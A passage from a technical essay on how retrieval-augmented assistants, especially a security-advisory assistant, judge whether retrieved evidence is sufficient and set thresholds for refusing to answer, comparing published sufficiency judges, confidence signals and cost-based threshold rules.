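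A higher threshold would not solve this. The best possible score for a draft with one unverifiable name is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so only a threshold above 0.95 would stop every such draft. That threshold would also stop nearly every good answer, including those whose names are all real.

The formula has two further weaknesses for this purpose. It counts names in the draft and ignores those in the question, so a draft that reads "Upgrade to the latest patched release" avoids the penalty by leaving the CVE number out. And an honest refusal may score worse than a wrong answer. Take a draft that reports finding no record of CVE-1900-48630. It repeats the unverifiable number, and a scorer would probably call it incomplete. With c = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, it gets

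s = 0.36 + 0.27 + 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.61

A system that picks its best draft by this score will prefer the wrong answer, which scores 0.85. Sainju and colleagues do not explain how their scorer treats a draft that declines to answer, so the completeness score of 0.1 is a guess, but any value below 0.9 would rank the drafts in the same order.

The threshold can also pass a draft whose evidence is relevant but insufficient. A draft with ρ = 1 and g = c = 0 scores exactly 0.4, which is not below the threshold. The score alone would therefore let through an answer with no grounding if its documents were on topic.

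A veto would work better than a penalty. If the identifier check found no record for a CVE number in the question, the system would refuse regardless of the other scores. But it would also refuse whenever a valid CVE number was missing from the list, and a knowledge graph that a language model extracted from documents, like the one at the Advanced Photon Source, will have many such gaps.

### What happened when the threshold moved

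Sainju and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 on 19 questions, most of them medium or hard, with up to three extra rounds of searching. They measured how many of the essential facts each answer contained and what share of its claims the evidence supported. Both measures rose modestly above 0.3, levelled off at around 0.7 to 0.8 and fell at 0.9. Because there were so few questions, the margins of error were wide and overlapping, and they saw no reason to change the deployed value of 0.4.

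In the sweep, every answer at a threshold of 0.5 differed from the one at 0.3, which Sainju and colleagues attribute to the system searching again for nearly every question. If so, most real drafts scored below 0.5, much lower than the 0.85 in the example above. A penalty of 0.05 could then sometimes push a draft below 0.4, but this would only start another search, which won't find a record for an invented item.

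Repeated searching takes time and may leave fewer claims supported. In a second test, the researchers set the threshold to 0.9, so that the loop ran for almost every question, and varied the number of rounds allowed. About 89% of claims were supported with no extra round and 91% with one, a difference well within the margin of error. With four or five extra rounds, 81% to 84% were supported. Most queries in these runs took 50 to 150 seconds, so a user who mistyped a CVE number could wait two minutes for an answer about the wrong vulnerability.

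The evidence that the loop helps with ordinary questions is also weak. In versions without the knowledge graph, the share of unsupported claims on the full set of 50 questions was 9.4% without the loop and 7.9% with it. On the 19 questions, the share was 7.1% without the loop and slightly higher, 7.7%, with it. The only component with a statistically reliable effect was the reranker, a model that reorders the search results before the system drafts an answer. When it was replaced with an older scorer that often failed completely, the share of essential facts included in the answers fell by 32.8 percentage points.

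None of these figures measures refusal. The paper's main text lists one of the 50 questions as unanswerable from the facility's records, while a table in the supplement lists none. Even one such question would be too few to show how often APS-RAG would decline to answer.

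## Judging whether the retrieved text is sufficient

A dedicated sufficiency judge is a model or classifier that takes the question and the retrieved text and labels or scores whether the text is enough. It fills the gap left by Self-RAG's labels and the Advanced Photon Source's score. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined sufficiency separately from relevance and checked a judge against human labels.

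### A definition that needs no answer key

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. The judge does not need the true answer, so a system can apply the definition to live questions.

A judge may combine facts from several passages, but it may not add a fact that the passages leave out. For example, text that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient to answer where Bob was born. Contradictory or inconclusive text is also insufficient.

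The same rule applies when a user asks "Which version fixes CVE X?" and the search finds the right advisory, but the advisory lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.4.1 of a library as affected and names no fixed version. Advisories often take this form. The OSV schema, a format for vulnerabilities in open-source packages, does not allow a version range to give both the last affected version and a fixed one, according to the copy published by MONARC, a risk-assessment project in Luxembourg. A model might answer "2.4.2", the next number. But the advisory is relevant and still insufficient, because it does not show that 2.4.2 exists or contains a fix, and 2.4.1 may just have been the newest release when the advisory was written.

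The definition has two limits for this use. It allows the context to contain a wrong answer, so a record of one of the invented SQLite flaws would count as sufficient for a question about that flaw. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a study of partly covered questions, points out that the definition also gives only a yes or a no. If the user asks whether version 2.3 is affected and which version fixes the flaw, and the advisory answers only the first question, a verdict of "insufficient" would hide that partial answer.

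### A rater checked against 115 human labels

Joren and colleagues built their judge, which they call an autorater, by prompting an existing model. The prompt tells the model to list the smaller questions it needs to answer to reach a verdict, including questions about any assumptions in the user's question. The model answers each one and then outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. For the example advisory, the smaller questions might be "Does the text describe CVE X?" and "Does it name a version that contains the fix?" The answer to the second is no, so the label should be 0.

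To check the rater, human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts from four public question sets. The researchers made the pairs difficult, for example by adding closely related text that did not contain the answer. They compared five methods with the human labels:

| Method | Needs the true answer | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
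| FLAMe, a 24B model trained for rating tasks | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with no example | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, which tests whether the text implies the true answer | Yes | 82.6% |
| A search for the true answer's wording | Yes | 80.9% |

In the best result, the rater labeled 107 of 115 contexts correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. The published precision and recall imply that it labeled about 4 of the roughly 53 insufficient contexts as sufficient, and about 4 sufficient contexts as insufficient.

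These were general-knowledge questions, and the researchers left out questions with false premises in their larger experiments. A question about an invented CVE has a false premise, so the 93% figure is not evidence of how the rater would handle one. The instruction to examine assumptions may help the rater with such questions.

### What the models of 2024 did

Joren and colleagues then used the human labels to see how five models answered. Newer models have replaced all five, so the results are now history. These are the figures for the three strongest:

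| Model | Right, sufficient text | Wrong, sufficient text | Refused, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

In the remaining cases with insufficient text, the models still answered correctly. This was much more common on three larger question sets, where strong models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly despite insufficient text. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied the missing information from its training.

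Models also refused less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who also co-wrote the paper, report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that the smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions whose retrieved text was insufficient. These were probably harder on average, so the documents may not account for the whole rise.

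Training the answering model to refuse did not work well here. On one question set, Mistral 7B refused 11.8% of the time before training and only 2.2% after. Its 2,000 training examples included 400 with insufficient text and "I don't know" as the answer. Song and colleagues had more success with a much larger training set, so the small number of examples may explain the result. A separate judge avoids the problem because it leaves the answering model unchanged.

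### Combining the label with the model's confidence

The simplest policy is to refuse whenever the label is 0. Joren and colleagues rejected it because it would discard the correct answers that models gave despite insufficient text. They combined two signals instead: the sufficiency label z, which is 1 or 0 and comes from the cheaper FLAMe model, and the answering model's confidence p in its own answer. For commercial models, p is the probability the model states for its likeliest answer. For open models, it comes from sampling 20 answers and repeatedly asking the model whether they are correct. A logistic regression, fitted on past answers, turns the two signals into one score:

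score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bp + cz))

The system answers if the score reaches a chosen threshold. On the question set HotpotQA, the combination raised accuracy on answered questions, compared with confidence alone, by more than 10 percentage points for Gemma at strict thresholds and by more than 5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for Gemma on another set, MuSiQue, where the fitted weight c was zero.

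This formula can allow the fixed-version error. With made-up weights a = −2, b = 3 and c = 2, suppose the rater correctly labels the advisory insufficient (z = 0) but the model is 90% confident in "2.4.2". The score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or about 0.67, so the system would answer if the threshold were 0.6.

That may be acceptable in a trivia test, where a right answer from memory counts as a success. But an advisory assistant should refuse whenever the retrieved text is labeled insufficient, because an unsupported answer is an error there even if it is true.

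### A list of missing facts

A veto tells the user nothing about what is missing. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, describe a judge that returns a yes or no and, with each "no", a list of missing facts. It has a fixed format with four fields. For the example advisory, a good output would be:

- **Sufficient:** false
- **Category:** attribute
- **Target:** CVE X
- **Slot:** fixed version
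- **Description:** the release that fixes CVE X

The program adds the target and slot to the original question and searches again. A second model selects useful sentences from the six documents found and adds them to the evidence. It selects the sentences by number, so it cannot reword them. The judge then assesses the question and all the collected sentences again. This process continues for up to four searches.

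To train the judge, Li and colleagues ran this loop on training questions and saved the evidence after each round. GPT-4o-mini labelled the saved evidence as sufficient or insufficient, counting only the supplied text even if the model could answer from its training. After filtering, 2,804 examples remained, and about half were labelled sufficient. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 90% of the 2,804 examples.

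The tests used three sets of general-knowledge questions. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, 43.3% of the system's answers exactly matched the reference answers, compared with 32.7% for the best earlier system using the same keyword search and answering model. The score fell to 39.2% with an untrained judge and 27.5% with no judge. The missing-fact list therefore seems to improve searching, but these scores do not measure refusal.

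Li and colleagues also report that the judge wrongly labeled evidence sufficient in 6.44% of HotpotQA cases and wrongly labeled it insufficient in 31.60%. They call the first figure a false-positive rate, but they also describe both figures as percentages of the whole evaluated set. If they are percentages of the whole set, the judge labeled more than 6.44% of the insufficient cases as sufficient.

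Both figures depend on a crude standard, which counts the evidence as sufficient if the system has retrieved every article that the test's creators listed as support. The example advisory would wrongly pass because it is the right document. The standard can also reject contexts that contain the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tested it on questions from conversations and found that 28% to 72% of the retrieved contexts that lacked the listed documents still contained the answer. The share rose with the quality of the search.

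The larger problem for an advisory assistant is that S2G-RAG never refuses. When its searches run out, it answers with whatever it has. When asked for a historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York, it searched four times and named the wrong district, even though its judge still found the evidence insufficient. An assistant built this way would also answer when asked which version fixes a vulnerability that has no fix, unless the developer adds a refusal after the last search. That refusal could use the missing-fact list to explain what the assistant couldn't find: "The advisory lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.4.1 as affected but names no fixed version."

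Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that works in a similar way. One component checks the question, the retrieved text and a draft answer, identifies what is missing and starts another search. The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even with three unrelated collections mixed in. Rashtchian and Juan do not report how often it refused when no answer existed.

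### A score before any answer exists

RINSE, from Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, produces a number instead of a label. It takes only the question and the retrieved passages, so it works with any answering model and can stop a question before that model runs. It combines three measurements:

1. **Coverage.** The program splits the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the best match for each in the passages.
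2. **Answer span.** A small model compares the likeliest answer in any passage with the option "no answer".
3. **Combined evidence.** A 1.5B language model processes the question and the five best passages together. The program measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient text produced in training.

For each measurement h, RINSE subtracts a correction c for the number of passages, then standardises the result with the training mean μ and standard deviation σ. The final score is the sum:

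s = Σ (h − c − μ) / σ

The training data are 13,600 records from six public question sets. For each test, Chen and colleagues fitted the score without records from the set being tested, although the answer-span model was trained separately on Google search questions. They tested RINSE on pairs of one sufficient and one insufficient case built from the same example, and counted how often the sufficient one scored higher (chance is 0.5). RINSE averaged 0.837 over six test sets, against 0.746 for Self-RAG's relevance label. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with the prompt from *Sufficient Context*, scored 0.784. A 1.5B model with the same prompt scored only 0.540, so this kind of rater seems to need a strong model.

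The comparison with GPT-6 Luna gives RINSE an advantage, however, because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels. It gave both halves of a pair the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the test set, and each tie counted as half a success. With at least 26% ties, its score of 0.784 means that it put at most 9% of pairs in the wrong order on average. RINSE put about 16% in the wrong order, if its finer scores rarely tie. RINSE is better at ranking evidence, but the result does not show that it makes better yes-or-no decisions.

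RINSE had a small effect on actual decisions. Chen and colleagues placed it in front of 12 open models and tested them on 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient cases. The models already had instructions to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. RINSE lowered the average share of insufficient cases answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also lowered the share of sufficient cases answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. The share of all answers that rested on insufficient text therefore fell only from about 42% to 39%. RINSE's main advantage is speed, with a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

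The example advisory would probably be difficult for RINSE. The text contains the CVE number and the word "version", so coverage would be high. It also contains "2.4.1", which looks like an answer. RINSE scored lowest on the two test sets that most resemble this case. It got 0.684 on SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote unanswerable questions about a given passage, and 0.773 on NeoQA, where the needed fact is missing but similar ones remain. Even if RINSE correctly gave the advisory a low score, that score would not identify the missing fact.

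### A probability for a set of linked facts

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name and a method called QCFSE-SA. Part of the method judges whether facts from a knowledge graph, rather than passages, are sufficient. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. The example advisory might become (CVE X, affects, library) and (CVE X, last affected version, 2.4.1), with no triple for a fixed version.

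The method uses the question and all the supplied triples to estimate how relevant each triple is and, separately, the probability that the whole set supports an answer. If this probability is below a threshold τ, the system replies that the information is insufficient. Otherwise, a language model answers using the triples and the relevance estimates.

The benchmark has 4,028 questions, each with five versions of its graph:

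- the intact graph;
- a graph with a necessary link removed;
- a graph with extra entities of the same type as the answer;
- a graph with extra, highly connected entities;
- a graph with the answer replaced by a false one.

The judge trained on a separate 4,250 questions, each with an intact and a severed graph. If γ is its raw score for a graph and m is a required margin, the main penalty for each pair is:

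penalty = ln(1 + e^(m − γ(intact) + γ(severed)))

With m = 1, the penalty is 0.13 when the intact graph has a raw score of 3 and the severed one has 0, and 1.31 when their scores are equal. Another term applies the same penalty to an intact graph paired with the wrong question, so that the judge does not score a graph highly just because it looks complete.

This training teaches the judge to rank graphs, but deciding when to refuse also requires a fixed cut-off, τ. Pham and colleagues chose τ on 300 further questions to maximise average accuracy over the five versions. Four of the five versions are answerable, so τ suits a mix in which a fifth of cases should end in refusal.

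Every multiple-choice question offered "insufficient information" as an option. The full method raised average accuracy from 57.17% to 62.78%. On severed graphs, the language model alone was right 55.41% of the time. Adding only the relevance estimates lowered this to 47.39%, because they drew attention to facts that were on topic but did not complete an answer. Adding the sufficiency threshold raised accuracy to 67.85%. The threshold also caused false refusals on graphs with extra entities of the answer's type, where accuracy fell from 66.63% with relevance estimates alone to 60.10%.

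For the example advisory, the output should be a probability below τ and a refusal, again with no indication of what is missing. This is less certain because about 99% of the severed graphs contained the text "Unknown entity", and the judge may have learned to detect that phrase. An advisory without a fixed version lacks the triple altogether, with no "Unknown entity" in its place.

### Could the judge be using its memory?

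A language model that learned in training which version fixes CVE X may label the advisory sufficient even if the advisory omits that version. To avoid this problem, *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), another study of sufficiency judges, dropped questions that models could answer without context. The risk is probably greatest for famous vulnerabilities and smallest for those published after the judge's training.

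Li and colleagues instruct the judge to count only the supplied text, but they did not test whether it followed this rule on facts it had memorised. The fifth graph in GRACE does test this, though mainly for the answering model. When the graph contained a false answer, the relevance estimates made the model 7.55 percentage points more likely to follow the graph.

NeoQA is a stronger control because its news events are invented, so no model can have memorised them. RINSE's score of 0.773 and GPT-6 Luna's 0.676 on it therefore cannot come from recall. Four methods that assess a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely above chance. One of them was a form of self-rated confidence that Joren and colleagues used in their combined score. Chen and colleagues ran these four with a 1.5B model, and a larger one might do better. Still, the result is a further reason against using confidence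 to overrule a sufficiency label when the facts are too new for the model to have learned.

### Could it be measuring topical overlap?

A judge might also score well by measuring how closely the text resembles the question. On SQuAD 2.0, counting shared words separates answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.993), but it scores only 0.573 at separating them from unanswerable questions that people wrote about the same passage.

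Chen and colleagues checked their own test sets for such shortcuts and found several. On HotpotQA, a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.941, higher than RINSE itself. On another set, IIRC, the number of passages alone scored 0.891. They then kept only pairs in which both halves matched on one shortcut:

| Test set | What matches in each pair | RINSE, all pairs | RINSE, matched pairs | GPT-6 Luna, matched pairs |
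|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Word overlap | 0.853 | 0.776 | 0.709 |
| IIRC | Number of passages | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| NeoQA | Number of supporting passages | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.567 |
| MuSiQue | Whether the answer's wording appears | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.730 |

Shortcuts therefore explain only part of RINSE's headline score. Each check removes only one shortcut, and others remain. On MuSiQue, a classifier that was not given the question scored about 0.76, which should be impossible if the test measured only sufficiency.

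A test set that prevents a judge from relying on memory may still let it rely on word overlap. RINSE scored 0.973 on Wikipedia articles created after July 2026, but word overlap alone scored 0.939 because the unanswerable questions often named something absent from the passage. A question about an invented CVE does the same, so an identifier check would be enough to catch it. NeoQA is the most convincing of the six sets because memory cannot help and word overlap scores no better than chance. Its results support the modest claim that these judges detect missing facts better than chance but still make many errors.

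None of these studies used security advisories, where nearly every retrieved text shares the question's vocabulary, but the paired design would be easy to adapt. A developer could take reviewed GitHub advisories that name a fixed version, make a copy of each that names the last affected version instead, and test whether the judge finds each text sufficient to answer "Which version fixes this?" Changing the version numbers in both texts would prevent the judge from relying on memory. Testing the edited copy with "Which versions are affected?", which it still answers, would show whether the judge had simply learned to reject edited text.

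## Setting the confidence threshold

If a sufficiency judge produces a score, the developer must choose the score below which the system refuses. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal, and on what share of incoming questions should be refused. It also depends on whether the score ranks good answers above bad ones. If it doesn't, moving the threshold mostly trades wrong answers for unnecessary refusals, or the reverse.

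### From passages to a score

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, describe a checker that runs after the language model has drafted an answer. It takes the question, the draft and the retrieved passages, and gives one of three labels:

- **Supported:** the passages establish the central content of the draft.
- **Refuted:** the passages contradict at least one of its central claims.
- **Insufficient:** anything else, such as a missing fact or an unresolved conflict between passages.

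The system answers only when the label is "supported". Suppose the draft answer is "Version 2.4.2 fixes CVE X". If the advisory lists versions up to 2.4.1 as affected but doesn't mention a fix, the label should be "insufficient". If it lists 2.4.3 as the first fixed release, the label should be "refuted". The system refuses in both cases, but in the second it could also point the user to 2.4.3.

SURE-RAG forms its score in four steps:

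1. A small classifier compares the draft with each passage separately and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither.
2. The program summarises these estimates, for example by the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement.
3. A logistic regression turns the summary into a probability for each of the three labels.
4. The program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

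s = P(supported) − βu

Here u rises when the estimates are spread out, when the passages conflict, or when the passages leave part of the draft uncovered, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The system answers if the label is "supported" and s is at least τ, the confidence threshold. With made-up values of P(supported) = 0.80, u = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the score is 0.65, so the system would refuse at a threshold of 0.7.

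Qiu and colleagues tested this on 4,026 examples built from 900 groups of HotpotQA questions. Some examples had complete evidence. In others the researchers removed a necessary fact, substituted related or irrelevant text, or altered the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. They compared SURE-RAG with two simpler scores from the same classifier, one that averages over the passages and one that takes the highest value. The table gives the selective risk, here the share of answers that the evidence does not support:

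| Coverage | SURE-RAG | Average over passages | Highest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.4% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
| 50% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 40.5% |
| 70% | 54.6% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

The paper's headline 37% cut in risk is a drop from 25.9% with another score to 16.4%, so it doesn't show how much a threshold improves on having none. The advantage disappears at 70% coverage, when the system answers 70% of the questions, but the test leaves little room for one there. The published figures suggest that only about a third of the examples were supported, so even with a perfect score, about half of the answers would be wrong at that coverage.

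Qiu and colleagues also tried to set thresholds that would keep the risk below a fixed limit, and found that strict limits left too few answers to be useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a procedure that picks the lowest threshold whose estimated upper bound on risk stays within a set limit, and refuses every question if no threshold qualifies.

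### What a wrong answer costs

A developer can also choose a threshold by putting a price on mistakes. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ, so that λ is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Refusing earns 0, so answering pays only when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ:

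p > λ / (1 + λ)

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. With λ = 1, the system should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. It needs to be at least 80% sure with λ = 4, the penalty in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), and at least 90% sure with λ = 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the rule in reverse, starting from a threshold t and setting the penalty for a mistake at t/(1 − t).

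For an advisory assistant, λ is probably well above 1, because a wrong version number can do far more harm than a needless refusal. Choosing the right value requires a judgement about consequences and can't be done from a benchmark alone.

The formula gives a threshold directly only if the score is a probability. SURE-RAG subtracts a penalty in computing its score s, so s is not a probability and λ = 4 does not imply τ = 0.8. The developer can instead try several thresholds on test questions and count the points each one earns.

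At 30% coverage, SURE-RAG gives about 25 supported answers and 5 unsupported ones for every 100 questions. At 50% coverage, it gives 32 and 18. Of the 20 extra answers, 7 are supported and 13 are unsupported, so they are worth giving only if λ is below about 0.5. Giving the first 30 answers is better than refusing every question only if λ is below about 5.

The same count can be made for any published threshold sweep. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports a sweep for a system called SABER. With Llama 3.1 8B, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 lowered coverage from 84.0% to 74.3% and selective risk from 27.1% to 21.0%. Per 100 questions, the higher threshold removes about 2.5 right answers and 7 wrong ones, which is worthwhile for any λ above about 0.35. Nearly three quarters of the removed answers were wrong, although selective risk fell by only 6.1 points.

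### How many of the questions are fabricated

Suppose a developer tests two thresholds on 900 answerable questions and 100 fabricated ones, and that every answer to an answerable question is right. These numbers are invented.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered | 850 of 900 | 700 of 900 |
| Fabricated questions answered | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Coverage | 87.0% | 70.2% |
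| Selective risk | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Points | 850 − 20λ | 700 − 2λ |

The strict threshold earns more points when

700 − 2λ > 850 − 20λ

which means 18λ > 150, or λ above about 8.3. It gives up 150 right answers to avoid 18 wrong ones.

Now suppose only 1% of the questions in real use are fabricated, and each threshold answers the same proportion of each kind as before. Out of 1,000 questions, 990 are answerable and 10 are fabricated. The loose threshold gives 935 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and the strict one gives 770 right answers and 0.2 wrong ones on average. The strict threshold gives up 165 right answers to avoid 1.8 wrong ones, so it is better only if λ is above about 92.

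In general, if f is the share of fabricated questions, the break-even penalty is

λ = (drop in the share of answerable questions answered / drop in the share of fabricated questions answered) × (1 − f) / f

The first factor is 0.167/0.18, or about 0.93, in both cases. The second rises from 9 to 99.

A developer who sets λ at 20 and relies on the test set would therefore choose the wrong threshold. The strict threshold scores 660 points on the test set, against 450 for the looser one, but in use it scores 766 against 895. A test set full of fakes is useful for measuring how often a system treats them as real, but a system whose threshold is tuned on it will refuse too often.

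The cost rule leads to the same result. The choice of threshold matters only for the questions that the system answers under the loose threshold alone. In the test, 150 of these 168 questions are answerable, so an answer to one of them has an 89% chance of being right. In use, the chance is 99%, although the questions have the same scores. A score calibrated on the test set would therefore understate the system's reliability in use.

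The remedy is to measure the answer rates for genuine and fabricated questions separately, then weight each rate by that type's share of real traffic. A developer can estimate the fabricated share by checking the identifiers in logged questions against the current CVE list. The estimate needs regular updating because a single widely copied list of invented CVE numbers could raise the share.

### Putting the penalty in the prompt

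Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer and letting it decide when to refuse may not work. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with penalties from 0.1 to 100 on models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models almost never refused, even on very hard exam questions where a high penalty made refusal the better choice for most of them.

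The researchers then applied the cost rule outside the model, using each model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's score on the hardest question set from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models compared improved, but they still scored below zero, the score for refusing every question. The rule was sound, but the stated confidence was often far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and differed from its real accuracy by an average of about 50 percentage points.

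Moon's experiment shows that a high refusal rate can easily hide a model's failure to follow the confidence threshold. It tested 12 versions of four small open models on short general-knowledge questions, with the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the models refused 20% of the questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they refused 91%. With that same wording, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the refusal rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the offer of a refusal and ignoring the threshold.

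The newest frontier models may follow a stated penalty better, but a threshold in the program is still easier to control because raising it can never increase the number of answers. The developer needs to calibrate it on questions like those the system will answer. When Moon calibrated such a threshold on one trivia set and applied it at 0.75 to another, it scored worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain".

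### Similarity scores as confidence

The easiest score to obtain is the similarity between the question and the best passage, which the search has already calculated. In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested how well this score predicts whether the search results include at least one relevant document, using 11 search models and 28 datasets.

They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 if every success scores higher than every failure, and about 0.5 if scores are random. It measures ranking across all thresholds, so it does not depend on which threshold the developer chooses.

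For the search model Instructor-Large, the top similarity score had an AUROC of 0.583 on ordinary search tasks, compared with 0.724 for the gap between the top score and the 25th. Suppose two questions both have a top score of 0.85, but the other 24 scores fall to 0.60 for the first question and stay above 0.80 for the second. The gap is 0.25 for the first question and less than 0.05 for the second, so using the gap gives higher confidence to the first search, where one document stands out.

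Instructor-Large was the most extreme case on these tasks. For BGE, another common search model, the figures were 0.749 and 0.805, and for keyword search the gap gave no advantage. The top score did much worse on questions that need logical reasoning, with AUROCs between 0.520 and 0.611 for all 11 models. The gap's AUROCs on those questions were between 0.605 and 0.653, better but still weak.

Holdcroft and colleagues also had a language model answer 1,384 of the reasoning questions from the top five documents. It got 63.5% right when it answered all of them. Accuracy rose only to 65.8% when it answered the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, but to 74.1% when it answered the 10% with the largest gaps. So even when the model used the better signal and refused 90% of the questions, it got about a quarter of its answers wrong.

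Both signals measure relevance, which is easier to detect than sufficiency. For the question about the invented CVE-1900-48630, several Electron advisories would probably get similar scores, and the small gap might correctly lead to a refusal. But several Linux distributors can also publish near-identical notices about a real CVE, and their similar scores would produce a small gap and perhaps a false refusal.

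### Errors on both sides of a cut-off

*EverydayGPT* (Nahal, 2026) describes a small question-answering system that refuses when the distance to the nearest passage is more than 1.5, where a smaller distance means greater similarity. For the question "Who invented backpropagation?", the nearest passage was unrelated, but the system accepted it because its distance was 1.48. For "Define cross-entropy", the distance was 1.52 and the system wrongly refused.

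Nahal suggests that 1.5 is slightly too strict, but no other value would handle both questions correctly. Any threshold loose enough to accept the second question would also accept the unrelated passage for the first. Because the score ranks these two cases in the wrong order, only a better score can fix the problem.

At this cut-off, the system also answered most questions outside its subjects. It refused 6% of the questions from one general-knowledge set and 12% from another. The collection may have contained useful passages for some of the questions it answered, but the low quality of the answers suggests that it did not for many.

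Questions that pass the distance check face a second threshold. The system extracts a candidate answer a from the passages and scores it:

c = min(1, 0.3 × (number of words in a / 25) + 0.4 × keyword overlap + 0.3η)

Here η is 0.3, 1.0 or 1.5, depending on whether the answer looks like the right type for the question. The system returns the extract if c is above 0.5. With η = 1.5, a five-word answer that shares no keywords with the question scores 0.06 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.51, so it passes. Nahal acknowledges that the formula is an uncalibrated heuristic. For a question about which version fixes a vulnerability, it would raise the score of any sentence of the right form, including one about another vulnerability.

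### When repeated answers agree on an error

Another common measure of confidence is agreement. The system asks the model the same question several times and refuses if the answers differ. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) examines a failure it calls retrieval-state lock-in, in which every attempt relies on the same bad search result.

In one example, the question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I. The search led to Ramesses II, who is associated with a neighbouring temple, and the model gave that answer in all five attempts. The retrieved passages contradicted it, but checking whether the attempts agree does not involve the passages.

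Julka counted how often GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer with no disagreement among five answers to the same question, using six sets of medical and general questions. This was true of 59% of the wrong answers with ordinary vector search and 42% with a system that searches a knowledge graph first. A threshold on disagreement can therefore catch at most 41% of the errors in the first system and 58% in the second, wherever the developer sets it. Generating more answers helped little. In a test with 20 answers per question on one of the sets, 68% of the errors from vector search still showed no disagreement.

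Lock-in doesn't explain all of these errors, because a model can also be consistently wrong despite good documents, and some of the questions were ambiguous. But an invented CVE number could easily cause lock-in. The same question normally retrieves the same Electron advisory, so five drafts may well copy the same release number from it.

Julka accepts an answer only if it passes three checks: the attempts mostly agree, the passages do not contradict the answer on balance, and the knowledge graph links the answer to the question. Of 1,117 answers, 86 (7.7%) passed, and 79 of those (91.9%) were right. Without the checks, 69.7% of the answers were right. When the same share of answers was selected by agreement alone, 81.4% were right, so the other two checks do improve accuracy.

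The combined result depends heavily on one set of clinical questions, which Julka had also used to tune the graph check. That set supplied 48 of the accepted answers, all correct. On the other five sets, 31 of the 38 accepted answers were correct (81.6%). By the cost rule, the gate is better than answering everything if λ is above about 2, but worse than refusing everything if λ is above about 11.

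The gate is also weaker on sufficiency than its low coverage suggests. Passages that neither support nor contradict an answer pass the second check, and they made up 74% of the cases in the clinical set. An advisory that names no fixed version would also pass, because it does not contradict the answer "2.4.2".

### Training the confidence

If a model's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether its answer is right, training may help. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from a numerical reward for each. A simpler method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the cost rule with λ = 1. CalibraRL adjusts these rewards in two ways.

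The reward for an answer also depends on the model's confidence c, the average probability it gave to the words it wrote:

- right answer: 1 − 0.5(1 − c)²
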